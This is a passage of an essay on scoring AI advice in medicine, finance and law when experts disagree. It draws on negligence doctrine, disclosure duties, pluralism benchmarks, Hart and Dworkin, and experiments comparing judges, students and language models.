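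Courts do sometimes find a common professional practice negligent. Nearly all solicitors in Hong Kong used to hand over a buyer's money in return for the seller's solicitor's promise to complete the sale. When one seller's solicitor ran off with the money, the Privy Council held that the buyer's solicitors had been negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

### Minority practice in the United States

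American courts faced the same problem and paid more attention to how many professionals support a practice. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a Pennsylvania surgeon had used a tourniquet while operating on a man's leg, and the man was left with nerve damage. Experts disagreed about whether using the tourniquet was acceptable. The trial judge told the jury that the surgeon was not liable if a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported him, and the jury found for him.

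The patient appealed, arguing that the test was whether a "considerable number" of physicians supported the practice. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, deciding that a defendant relying on the "two schools of thought" rule needs the support of physicians who are both respected and numerous. The rule is a complete defence, so the court did not want support from a handful of eminent doctors to be enough. An opinion in a later case, *Gala v. Hamilton*, adds that one person's writings do not make a school if nobody else has adopted them.

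Other states have protected doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of the profession, which can be an easier standard to meet. The Texas Supreme Court rejected both phrases in 1977, in a case about a disputed operation for emphysema. It worried that jurors would think they had to poll the profession, and said they should instead consider what a reasonable and prudent doctor would have done.

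The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, has moved in the same direction. Its restatements summarise the law and often influence courts. In May 2024 its members approved the first one on medical malpractice. The new standard is the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers". UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that custom informs this standard but does not determine it. Juries may therefore override custom, according to epocrates' *A new legal standard for medical negligence* (2025), although each state decides how much of the restatement to adopt.

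In 1974 the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's custom. Their patient, Barbara Helling, had lost much of her sight to glaucoma at 32. They had not tested her for it earlier because the profession did not routinely test people under 40, only about 1 in 25,000 of whom had the disease. The court ruled that they should have tested her anyway because the test was cheap and harmless.

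That decision is harder to defend than the one about the Hong Kong solicitors. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 young patients to find one case, and would presumably raise many false alarms. The judges saw only the patient whom the custom had harmed. Giving courts more power over experts makes it easier to correct a bad custom, but it also gives hindsight more influence.

### Turning the doctrine into a scoring rule

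An evaluator can score AI advice in a similar way. For each case, she draws up the acceptable set, which contains all the answers that a competent body of experts would defend. If *Aᵢ* is the acceptable set for case *i* and *aᵢ* is the advice, then

error = 0 if *aᵢ* is in *Aᵢ*, and 1 if it is not

If the advice is a number, she can also record how far outside the set it falls. Suppose she accepts anything from 50% to 80% in shares for the 40-year-old client. The adviser who recommended 50% to 70% has then made no errors, and advice of 90% would be 10 points too high.

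Accepting every answer that falls between the experts' answers makes sense for shares but not for every question. For example, a surgeon may be right to operate or to wait, but nobody would defend doing half the operation.

The hard part is deciding which opinions enter the set, and the legal rules differ on this.

| Legal rule | What makes an answer acceptable | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
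| Bolam | A responsible body of professionals accepts it | The profession, in effect |
| Bolitho | The same, and the reasoning withstands logical analysis | The judge |
| Two schools of thought | A considerable number of respected professionals advocate it | The jury, after hearing experts |
| 2024 restatement | It is competent care by the standards of similar providers | The jury, which may override custom |

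An evaluator could combine Bolitho and the Pennsylvania rule. One group of experts would propose answers with their reasons, and a different group would remove any answers whose reasons are unsound. The evaluator should publish the remaining answers before testing a chatbot, so that nobody can change them to raise or lower a particular model's score.

The group that proposes answers has to be fairly large. If 10% of physicians favour a treatment, a panel of 10 has a 35% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 25 has a 7% chance. An evaluator with a small panel will therefore mark some respectable advice as wrong. She can reduce this problem by also searching published guidelines for answers that her panel missed.

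A generous set creates a different problem, because poor advice can pass. Unlike a soft label, the acceptable set doesn't reflect how many experts favour each answer. A chatbot that tells every client to hold 60% in shares will pass whenever 60% is in the set, which could be the case for most clients. The evaluator should report how well a single fixed answer would have scored, to show how demanding the test is.

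### Bias inside the acceptable set

Suppose a chatbot advises patients who each have three acceptable treatments, costing $1,000, $2,000 and $6,000. Physicians choose the cheapest for 50% of such patients, the middle one for 30% and the most expensive for 20%, for an average cost of $2,300 per patient. The chatbot always recommends the most expensive. It makes no errors, but its patients pay an average of $3,700 more than the physicians' patients.

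An evaluator can tell that a chatbot favors the most expensive treatment only by looking at many recommendations, because some competent physician would have made any one of them. The pattern becomes clear quickly. If the chatbot chose as physicians do, it would have about a one in ten million chance of recommending the most expensive treatment ten times in a row. The evaluator should therefore count errors first, then compare the distribution of the chatbot's choices with that of the experts' choices.

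A difference between the two distributions doesn't prove that the chatbot is at fault. Physicians may themselves favour expensive treatments because they earn more from them, or the most expensive treatment may be slightly better. But anyone defending the chatbot now has to justify its general preference, and showing that each choice was acceptable is no longer enough.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences with 50 medical dilemmas, each with two options that physicians had judged reasonable. In one, a psychiatrist must decide whether to hold a patient against their will or let them go. The researchers put the dilemmas to 25 American physicians once and to 12 language models ten times each.

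In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The typical model made the same choice at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

This consistency is not a fault in itself. Each physician answered only once, and a physician who faced the same dilemma ten times might also give the same answer each time. But a patient who dislikes one physician's priorities can see another, whereas millions of people may consult the same model.

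Chandak and colleagues then inferred the values behind the choices. They labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated each of four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. Holding the psychiatric patient, for example, may prevent harm but violates autonomy. Someone who keeps choosing the option that favours autonomy, however poorly it does on the other three principles, gets a high weight for autonomy.

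Eight of the 12 models were within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, were further from the physicians' combined profile than 95% of the physicians were. These four gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians. Both options in every case were reasonable, so none of their choices was necessarily an error, but taken together the choices tended to go against what the patients wanted.

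The exact weights are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the options, the top value changed for half of the models, although GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained among the furthest from the physicians. The 25 physicians were also volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. It is therefore more certain that some models lean than how far they lean.

A more direct check is to change what the patient wants and see whether the advice changes to match. Basu (2026) did this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with four models and two cases, one of cancer and one of chest discomfort. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations 3.5 out of 5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. When the patient stated a preference, every model acknowledged it every time, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Where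 Basu had predicted the direction of the change, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved that way only 62.5% of the time.

Two cases are too few to show how any of these models behaves across medicine, and no clinician checked the ratings. But the method would suit a larger study. If a chatbot recommends aggressive treatment even to patients who say they want to avoid it, pointing to physicians who would recommend it to other patients no longer justifies the advice.

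### Suitable advice and best-interest advice

American financial regulators ran into this weakness with human advisers. Brokers used to work under a suitability rule, which required a recommendation to fit the customer. Many investments can be suitable for the same person, so a broker could pick the one that paid the highest commission.

Suppose two funds track the same index, one charging 0.05% a year and the other 0.75%. If the index returns 5% a year, $100,000 grows to about $426,000 in the cheaper fund after 30 years and $349,000 in the more expensive one. If a broker always recommended the more expensive fund, every recommendation might still count as suitable.

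The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was concerned that existing rules did not require recommendations to be in the customer's best interest. Its *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), still in force in 2026, requires brokers to act in that interest and not put their own ahead of it. Disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough to comply.

The SEC staff's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations* explains that a broker needs a reasonable basis for the recommendation, given the facts at the time. The rule does not prescribe a correct portfolio. Brokers should compare reasonably available alternatives and must always consider cost, but they can't meet the standard just by choosing the cheapest option.

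The staff also say that an adviser who lacks enough information about a client should generally not recommend anything until they have it. By that standard, a chatbot answers too soon if it tells someone with $50 where to invest it without asking about debts or savings. An evaluator can use this standard whether or not the law applies it to general-purpose chatbots.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority also requires personal recommendations to suit the client's goals, finances and knowledge. Since 2023 it has required firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers. Since April 2026 it has also allowed "targeted support", in which a firm makes a suggestion for a group of people in similar circumstances. Such a suggestion is less personal than full advice, so an evaluator should judge it by whether it suits the group.

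### Disclosure as a separate duty

An adviser can recommend an acceptable option and still fail the client by hiding the others. The UK Supreme Court established this for doctors in the 2015 Montgomery case, whose facts it summarised in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Nadine Montgomery was pregnant, diabetic and small. Diabetic women who delivered vaginally had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would not fit through the pelvis. Montgomery's doctor did not tell her about this risk because the doctor thought she would then ask for a caesarean, which the doctor believed was not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and complications during the delivery left him with severe disabilities.

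Under Bolam, the doctor could have defended her silence by finding responsible colleagues who would also have said nothing. The court refused to apply Bolam to the duty to disclose risks and alternatives, because how much risk to accept depends partly on the patient's values, on which doctors have no special expertise. Doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

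Montgomery left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. That question arose in the case of Neil McCulloch, who went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and it was unclear whether he had pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. The day after he left hospital the second time, his heart stopped and he died. His family argued that she should at least have discussed the drugs with him. One expert said that doctors usually prescribed them even to patients who were not in pain, while another saw no benefit in them for such a patient.

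The Supreme Court ruled against the family and applied Bolam to the choice of alternatives. It gave the example of a doctor with ten possible treatments, each supported by a responsible body of opinion. If she judges only four reasonable, and a responsible body agrees with her, she has to tell the patient about just those four, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would offer the remaining six.

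The family's lawyer objected that what patients learn would then depend on which doctor they happen to see. The court replied that doctors should not have to present treatments they consider unreasonable. It feared that doctors would otherwise bombard patients with information and be unable to predict which options a judge would later think they should have mentioned. *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024), a note on the case, criticised the return to Bolam.

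Those reasons are weaker for a chatbot being tested. An evaluator can fix the list of alternatives in advance, so the chatbot's developer doesn't have to guess what she will decide later. A chatbot can also mention that some doctors offer a treatment without itself endorsing the treatment, and the user can ask for more or less detail. The worry about overload still applies, because a user who reads about ten treatments may overlook the four that matter.

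The evaluator should therefore score disclosure separately. A chatbot that tells a 42-year-old woman in London to wait until 50 for a mammogram has made a recommendation in the acceptable set, but it fails on disclosure if it doesn't mention that other guidelines start at 40 or 45.

### Measuring whether a chatbot reports the range of views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) calls a language model Overton-pluralistic if it makes this kind of disclosure, giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public will tolerate at a given time.

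Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Popularity alone would not satisfy any of the legal tests. Many people believe that antibiotics cure colds, for example, but no responsible body of physicians does. For professional advice, an evaluator should take the reasonable answers from the acceptable set rather than from an opinion poll.

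*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the proportion of reasonable views that a reply includes, from validity, the proportion of the reply's views that are reasonable. Suppose the evaluator accepts four of the ten treatments in the Supreme Court's example.

| Reply | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all ten treatments | 100% | 40% |
| Lists two of the four reasonable ones | 50% | 100% |
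| Lists exactly the four reasonable ones | 100% | 100% |

An evaluator who measured only coverage would reward the chatbot for bombarding the patient.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions about politics and values, and eight models. Participants wrote their own views, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well each model's reply represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

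The models covered between 35% and 41% of the views on average. Even the best reply for each view from any of the eight models would have brought coverage to only 69%. These models are now old, but the study also shows how much the score depends on the weight given to each view. On gun control, the researchers found six views. A reply that covered only the most popular one (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 33% if all views counted equally, and 66% if each counted in proportion to its number of supporters.

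Coverage is also different from political neutrality. Across seven of the models, human raters tended to see those with higher coverage as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the distinction makes sense because a bland reply can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

Coverage was much higher in Chandak and colleagues' medical dilemmas, where replies mentioned an average of 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides equally, before recommending one option. Yet the same models almost always made the same choice, so a chatbot can disclose a disagreement well and still lean to one side. An evaluation that measures only disclosure would miss that lean, which appears in the distribution of choices.

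Disclosure can also depend on what the user has said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) compared models' replies with the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit discussions and found that coverage of those opinions fell when the user revealed a belief of their own. A patient who says she is leaning towards surgery may therefore hear less about the alternatives, although she needs to know about them as much as anyone.

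One peer reviewer objected that the study treated a view from a few Reddit comments much like a far more popular one. The same objection applies to professional advice. If 95 of 100 specialists recommend one treatment and five recommend another, a reply with a paragraph on each makes the question look evenly balanced, and readers may give the minority view too much credit.

If views are weighted by how many experts hold them, a reply that leaves out a small minority view is penalized only slightly, yet leaving out the bacterial theory of ulcers in the early 1980s would have been a mistake. The number of experts who hold a view is separate from the evidence for it, so a good reply reports roughly how many hold the minority view and what they base it on.

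The 42-year-old woman needs only a few sentences about the different starting ages for mammograms, with the main reason for each. Some clinics sell thermography, which looks for cancer by measuring breast heat, as an alternative to mammograms. Presenting it as a reasonable option would make the reply less valid and might lead her to skip a test that works.

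## Legal questions without a settled answer

Lawyers disagree about the law just as physicians disagree about treatment. Suppose a landscaper installs a ground-level trampoline in a customer's lawn and a child breaks a leg on it. The landscaper pays the family $90,000, but his insurer won't reimburse him because the policy covers only "landscaping". He asks a chatbot whether to sue the insurer. An evaluator could score the reply against any of three references.

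| Reference | Answer for the landscaper |
|---|---|
| What the courts will probably decide | He has a 30% chance, because local judges have ruled for the insurer in seven of ten similar disputes |
| What the best reading of the legal sources requires | The policy covers him, because he dug and turfed the ground, and courts should read an unclear policy against the insurer that wrote it |
| What practising lawyers would say | Accept any offer above $7,000, because a lawsuit would cost $20,000 and 30% of $90,000 is only $27,000 |

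A chatbot that replies "your policy covers this, so sue" has read the policy correctly and given the landscaper bad advice.

The trampoline comes from an American case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, in which an appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, used AI to help decide whether installing it counted as landscaping. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, note that what he learned did not affect the result, because the court decided the appeal on a different issue. An answer key that recorded only the meaning of "landscaping" would have omitted that issue.

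Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that by "the law" he meant prophecies of what the courts will do. Evaluators can check such prophecies against later rulings. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court data. The model correctly predicted 82% of the cases in the term that began in October 2024, and 74% of the justices' individual votes. Always guessing that the Court will reverse the lower court would be right in roughly 70% of cases. The model also learns the justices' personalities and preferences, which may improve its forecasts but which a lawyer could not cite in a brief as reasons to rule for a client.

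### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Two philosophers of law famously disagreed about whether an unsettled legal question has a best reading at all. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car. In Hart's view, the rule doesn't settle the doubtful case, so the judge has discretion and makes a little new law by deciding it.

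Ronald Dworkin replied that law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges were applying a principle that already bound them. In his view, a judge should look for the interpretation that best fits past decisions and also justifies them morally. He believed that nearly every hard case has a right answer, even if only an imaginary judge with unlimited time could be sure of finding it.

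Dworkin also argued that if judges make new law in hard cases, they unfairly punish the loser for breaking a duty that did not exist at the time. Hart answered that where the law is unclear, the loser had no settled expectation to disappoint. He accepted that judges use principles, but thought that principles can conflict or fail to settle a case, which leaves the judge to choose. Dworkin could say that the two dissenting judges in *Riggs* made a mistake, while Hart could say that the law had allowed either result.

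Suppose six of ten lawyers think a landscaper's insurance policy covers him and four think it doesn't. An evaluator who agrees with Hart that the law can leave a question open could accept both answers and mark down any reply that states one of them as settled. An evaluator who agrees with Dworkin that the question has a right answer would think either the six or the four are wrong. Her answer key should contain one answer and how confident she is in it, since she can't be certain which is right. Both evaluators would penalise false certainty, so the scores they give on the day of the test might be almost the same.

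The two views differ when a court later rules against the landscaper. Dworkin would treat the ruling as evidence, though not proof, that "covered" was wrong all along. Hart would say the ruling changed the law, so a chatbot that said "arguably covered" the day before made no mistake. A legal answer key therefore needs a date, and an evaluator who corrects old scores after each new judgment has adopted Dworkin's view, perhaps unknowingly.

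Dworkin's theory explains why lawyers on both sides of a hard case argue as if it had a right answer, but it gives an evaluator no procedure for finding that answer. One proposed shortcut is to ask language models for the ordinary meaning of a legal text. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen object, in Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), that this replaces a judge's decision about what the law is with a prediction of many people's subjective judgments. Their objection applies however accurate the prediction is. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues similarly that fluent text is not enough to make an interpretation legitimate.

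Models also perform poorly in practice. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), changing the format of a question could lead a model to a wildly different interpretation, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. If an evaluator used one model's reading as the answer key for scoring advice, that key would depend on how she phrased the question.

### Judges, students and GPT-4o

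*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* describes an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed to separate the influence of law from that of sympathy. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. Each judge saw one of four versions, in which a precedent either supported the conviction or did not, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. The precedent was weak, and the defendant's personal qualities were legally irrelevant.

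The precedent had no detectable effect on the 31 judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rate at which the judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2023) compared these judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored how appealing the defendant was. They also read the documents in a different pattern and gave different written reasons.

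Only about 15 judges saw each defendant, so the 45-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 80 points. The direction of the sympathy effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. With so few judges, a 20- or 30-point effect of precedent could also easily have gone unnoticed, so the experiment doesn't show that judges ignore precedent.

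In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, which matched the students' results and was the opposite of the judges'. Mousicos (2025) writes in a news report that GPT-4o followed the law in over 90% of cases, that the students followed precedent in 85%, and that sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time. The experiment could not have measured this last figure, because no judge saw both defendants.

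Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had the chatbot Claude draft, suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A handful of prompts can't establish that, since different training might have changed the behaviour without changing the architecture.

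### Is following precedent a bias?

GPT-4o's behaviour was biased as a forecast of what judges do. Suppose judges uphold the conviction 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 85% for the other, while a model upholds it 62% of the time for both. The model overestimates the rate by 22 points for the sympathetic defendant and underestimates it by 23 points for the other, so the errors almost cancel in the average. A lawyer preparing an appeal would want to know that the client's life story might help, but GPT-4o failed to account for this even when asked for a prediction.

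Ignoring sympathy was correct if the reference standard is the best reading of the law. The experimenters chose personal qualities that had no bearing on the legal issue, so even Dworkin's ideal judge, who weighs moral principles, should have reached the same result for both defendants. Under this standard, the human judges were biased. Judges tend to endorse this standard in public. Elena Kagan, for example, told senators "it's law all the way down", according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

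The strong effect of precedent on GPT-4o is harder to assess. A weak precedent deserves some weight, but nobody has established how much. If it should have decided only the closest cases, a model that nearly always follows it gives it too much weight and is also biased by the best-reading standard. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o was consistent, but it may have been consistently too deferential to precedent.

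Nobody ran the experiment on practising lawyers, so there are no results for the remaining reference. The closest substitute is the professors' prediction, which describes GPT-4o much better than the judges. But the professors were predicting what judges would do, and a practising lawyer advising the defendant would probably prepare both the legal argument and the sympathetic story. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2025) concludes that lay people behave very differently from expert judges in legal tasks, which is a reason not to infer one group's answers from another's.

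Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the human judges. In passages that Norton and Rapoport quote, they argue that human judges can depart from rules when following them would produce a bad outcome, while GPT-4o decided cases almost the way law students do. They say GPT-4o must therefore be worse, unless students are better judges than professionals. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture, asking whether anyone would want law students to be judges.

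This argument infers what judges ought to do from what experienced judges did, the step that Elqayam and Evans objected to in psychology. Judges may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a dishonest witness but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. Their willingness to bend a rule is a strength when following it would produce an injustice. The experiment did not test that, because how likeable a convicted man seems has no bearing on whether the legal rule is just.

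Posner had a different reason for preferring human judges in close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His reason concerns who should hold power, and it would apply even to a model that matched every judge's decision. It is a weaker objection to a chatbot that only advises a client, since the client and the court can still disagree with it.

Some researchers avoid choosing between judges by averaging their sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, and uses the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges'. But if the judges' average is too severe, a fairer sentence would look too lenient against this benchmark.

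### Rules, standards and newer models

The follow-up used a more mundane case, from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). They had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident. Each judge sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming follows a rule, under which judges apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, under which they apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers treated this as the state where both parties lived. They also varied which party was more sympathetic.

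In 2026 Posner and Saran gave the case to language models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than GPT-4o but no longer the latest.

| Experiment | Who decided | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | None detected | 45 points |
| War crimes appeal | 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |
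| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Followed the rule about 77% of the time and the standard less than half the time | None detected |
| Car accident | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Followed both every time | None |

Some other models did depart from the law, so not all language models are perfectly formalist. The judges' results also weaken the case for treating sympathy as judicial wisdom, since sympathy made no detectable difference in the larger experiment. The judges departed from the law mostly out of habit. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog, Klerman and Spamann say that judges who should have used the modern standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs.

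Few lawyers would dispute that the roughly 23% of decisions that departed from the Wyoming rule were mistakes. Posner and Saran also count departures from the standard as errors, but accept that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives. Someone could reasonably argue that the place of the accident is the most significant connection. Hart would expect such disagreement, because it is doubtful how a phrase like "most significant relationship" applies in very many cases. The models' perfect score under the standard, unlike their perfect score under the rule, therefore depends on an answer key that is open to argument.

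The case also shows that judges can depart from the apparent best reading of the law. A chatbot that told a plaintiff in South Dakota, with complete confidence, that the court would apply her home state's law would match the answer key, but more than half of the judges in the experiment did something else. She should hear both the key's answer and how the judges ruled before she decides whether to settle, particularly if one state's law caps her damages.

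### How legal test sets write their answers

Early tests of legal AI mostly avoided unsettled questions. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes LegalBench, published in 2023, as a collection of legal reasoning tasks scored against fixed labels or reference answers. Other tests of the period used multiple choice. A label works well for a question such as whether a contract contains a non-compete clause. If two appeals courts disagree about whether such a clause is valid, the person writing the label has to choose which court to follow, specify where the client lives, or leave the question out.

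Newer professional tests use rubrics, which are lists of criteria like HealthBench's. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts agreed on scoring standards for eight kinds of requirement, including how to respond under uncertainty. They then wrote criteria for each question, and a different expert carried out each of three rounds of annotation. Having a standard for uncertainty allows the test to include unsettled questions, because a reply can earn points for explaining that the answer is unclear. But the rubric still has to describe an ideal answer, so the experts must agree on what belongs in that answer even if they disagree about which side would win.

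*PRBench* (2025) reports that specialists who had not written the tasks judged 93.9% of the criteria to be accurate, relevant and well constructed. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the reviewers saw each criterion before judging it. A reviewer may accept that a reply should mention a time limit even if she would not have thought of it herself. The figure also doesn't measure how many important criteria were missing, or whether two lawyers would agree that a particular reply met a given criterion.

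When lawyers grade whole answers independently, they agree much less. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the grades differ only because the essays do. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script out of 18, and the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. Three reviewers who graded German case solutions for a more recent AI benchmark reached a reliability of 0.63.

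An AI grader that agrees with one lawyer at 0.6 may therefore do as well as another lawyer would, but the same score against the average of 17 lawyers would be poor. Nagl found that studies of AI graders use different references and rarely report how much the human graders agreed with each other, which readers need to know to interpret the AI grader's score.

Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers judge answers better by comparing them than by scoring them. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices between two answers. Rankings based on the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings based on the rubric scores had 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half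 the time.

The gap between the two methods was much smaller for single judgments. Attorneys picked the intended better answer 66.9% of the time in direct comparisons, while it scored higher on the rubric 54.2% of the time. Combining many judgments widens the gap. Each pair of answers had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, but at 54.2% it will be right only about 64% of the time.

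Comparison is therefore a good way to rank answers, but it can't show that the winning answer is correct, because both might misstate the law. The intended order is also a reference standard itself, since it came from the prompts, which one experienced attorney had reviewed. Yang and colleagues considered using real case outcomes and rejected them. A strong brief can lose because the facts are unfavorable or the judge is unsympathetic, so outcomes are a poor standard for judging the quality of legal work, though a sensible one for judging predictions.

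Law schools have long graded questions with more than one good answer, and German courts have set rules for doing so. An examiner must not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons, although a weakly argued one can earn fewer marks. The examiner also must not penalize a mistake again when later steps merely follow from it. For example, a candidate who wrongly decides that a contract exists can still earn marks for correctly working out what the seller would owe under it.

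Nagl reports that nobody has yet tested whether AI graders follow either rule. Even when a rubric includes unsettled questions, the grader may therefore reward only the solution the rubric's writers had in mind. One could test this directly by writing two equally well-argued answers to the landscaper's question, one concluding that the policy covers him and the other that it doesn't, and checking whether the grader gives them the same score.

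## Tests that need no agreed best answer

Giving a grader two equally well-argued answers to the landscaper's question could expose a fault in the grader even if nobody knows whether the landscaper's policy covers him. An evaluator can test advice in a similar way by changing something that should make no difference, changing something that should, or inventing a problem whose answer she can calculate.

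### Changing what should not matter

Suppose a chatbot recommends 70% in shares when a client lists the funds in her plan in one order, and 50% when she lists them in reverse. This is an invariance test, and the chatbot has failed it. The evaluator doesn't know the right percentage, but she can still put a lower limit on the error. If *a₁* and *a₂* are the two recommendations and *r* is the unknown right answer, then

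|*a₁* − *r*| + |*a₂* − *r*| ≥ |*a₁* − *a₂*|

The two errors therefore add up to at least 20 points, whatever *r* is, so their average is at least 10. The average could be higher, for example 20 points if the right answer is 80%.

If competent planners would defend any figure from 50% to 80%, neither answer is an error. But no planner would defend letting the order of a list determine how much risk the client takes.

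Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans ran invariance tests on 48 language models in a January 2026 paper. LeCompte reports in *AIs Only Human?* that they wrote 25 pairs of prompts, each with one neutral and one slanted version, for each of 11 biases. Schmitt (2026), in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*, describes a bond that had a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating in one version and a 10% chance of losing it in the other. The models were much more likely to recommend an investment when the wording was positive. In another test, the researchers supplied everything needed to value a stock and added that it had traded at $50 a year earlier, and the old price influenced the models' valuations.

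Newer models were less prone to both faults. Other researchers have found similar faults. In a case study by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, presenting the same data positively or negatively led to different evaluations, especially of a fund's losses and of how many clients it kept. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites research in which models' choices between two investments depended on which one came first.

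*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on 220 decision scenarios and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The answers fitted a known human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. These percentages are hard to interpret alone because a model answering multiple-choice questions at random would also pick the biased option some of the time.

Noise causes a similar problem. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the same prompt, GPT-5.2's recommended proportion of shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points. If an evaluator asks each version of a question once, the gap between the two answers will vary by about 9.2 points (6.5 × √2) from noise alone. She would need about 340 pairs of answers for a true difference of one point to reach two standard errors.

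### Deciding what is irrelevant

The order of a list is clearly irrelevant to an investment, but other changes are more debatable. A bond with a 90% chance of keeping its rating is equivalent to one with a 10% chance of losing it only if both figures are exact. If "90%" means at least 90% and "10%" means at least 10%, the first bond is safer. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) cites Mandel's research on a famous problem about 600 people with a deadly disease. Respondents react differently to a programme that will save 200 people and one under which 400 will die, but most of the difference disappeared when Mandel took into account how they interpreted the numbers.

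The old stock price may also carry information. An analyst who values a share at $90 and then learns that investors paid $50 for it a year ago might reasonably wonder whether she has missed something.

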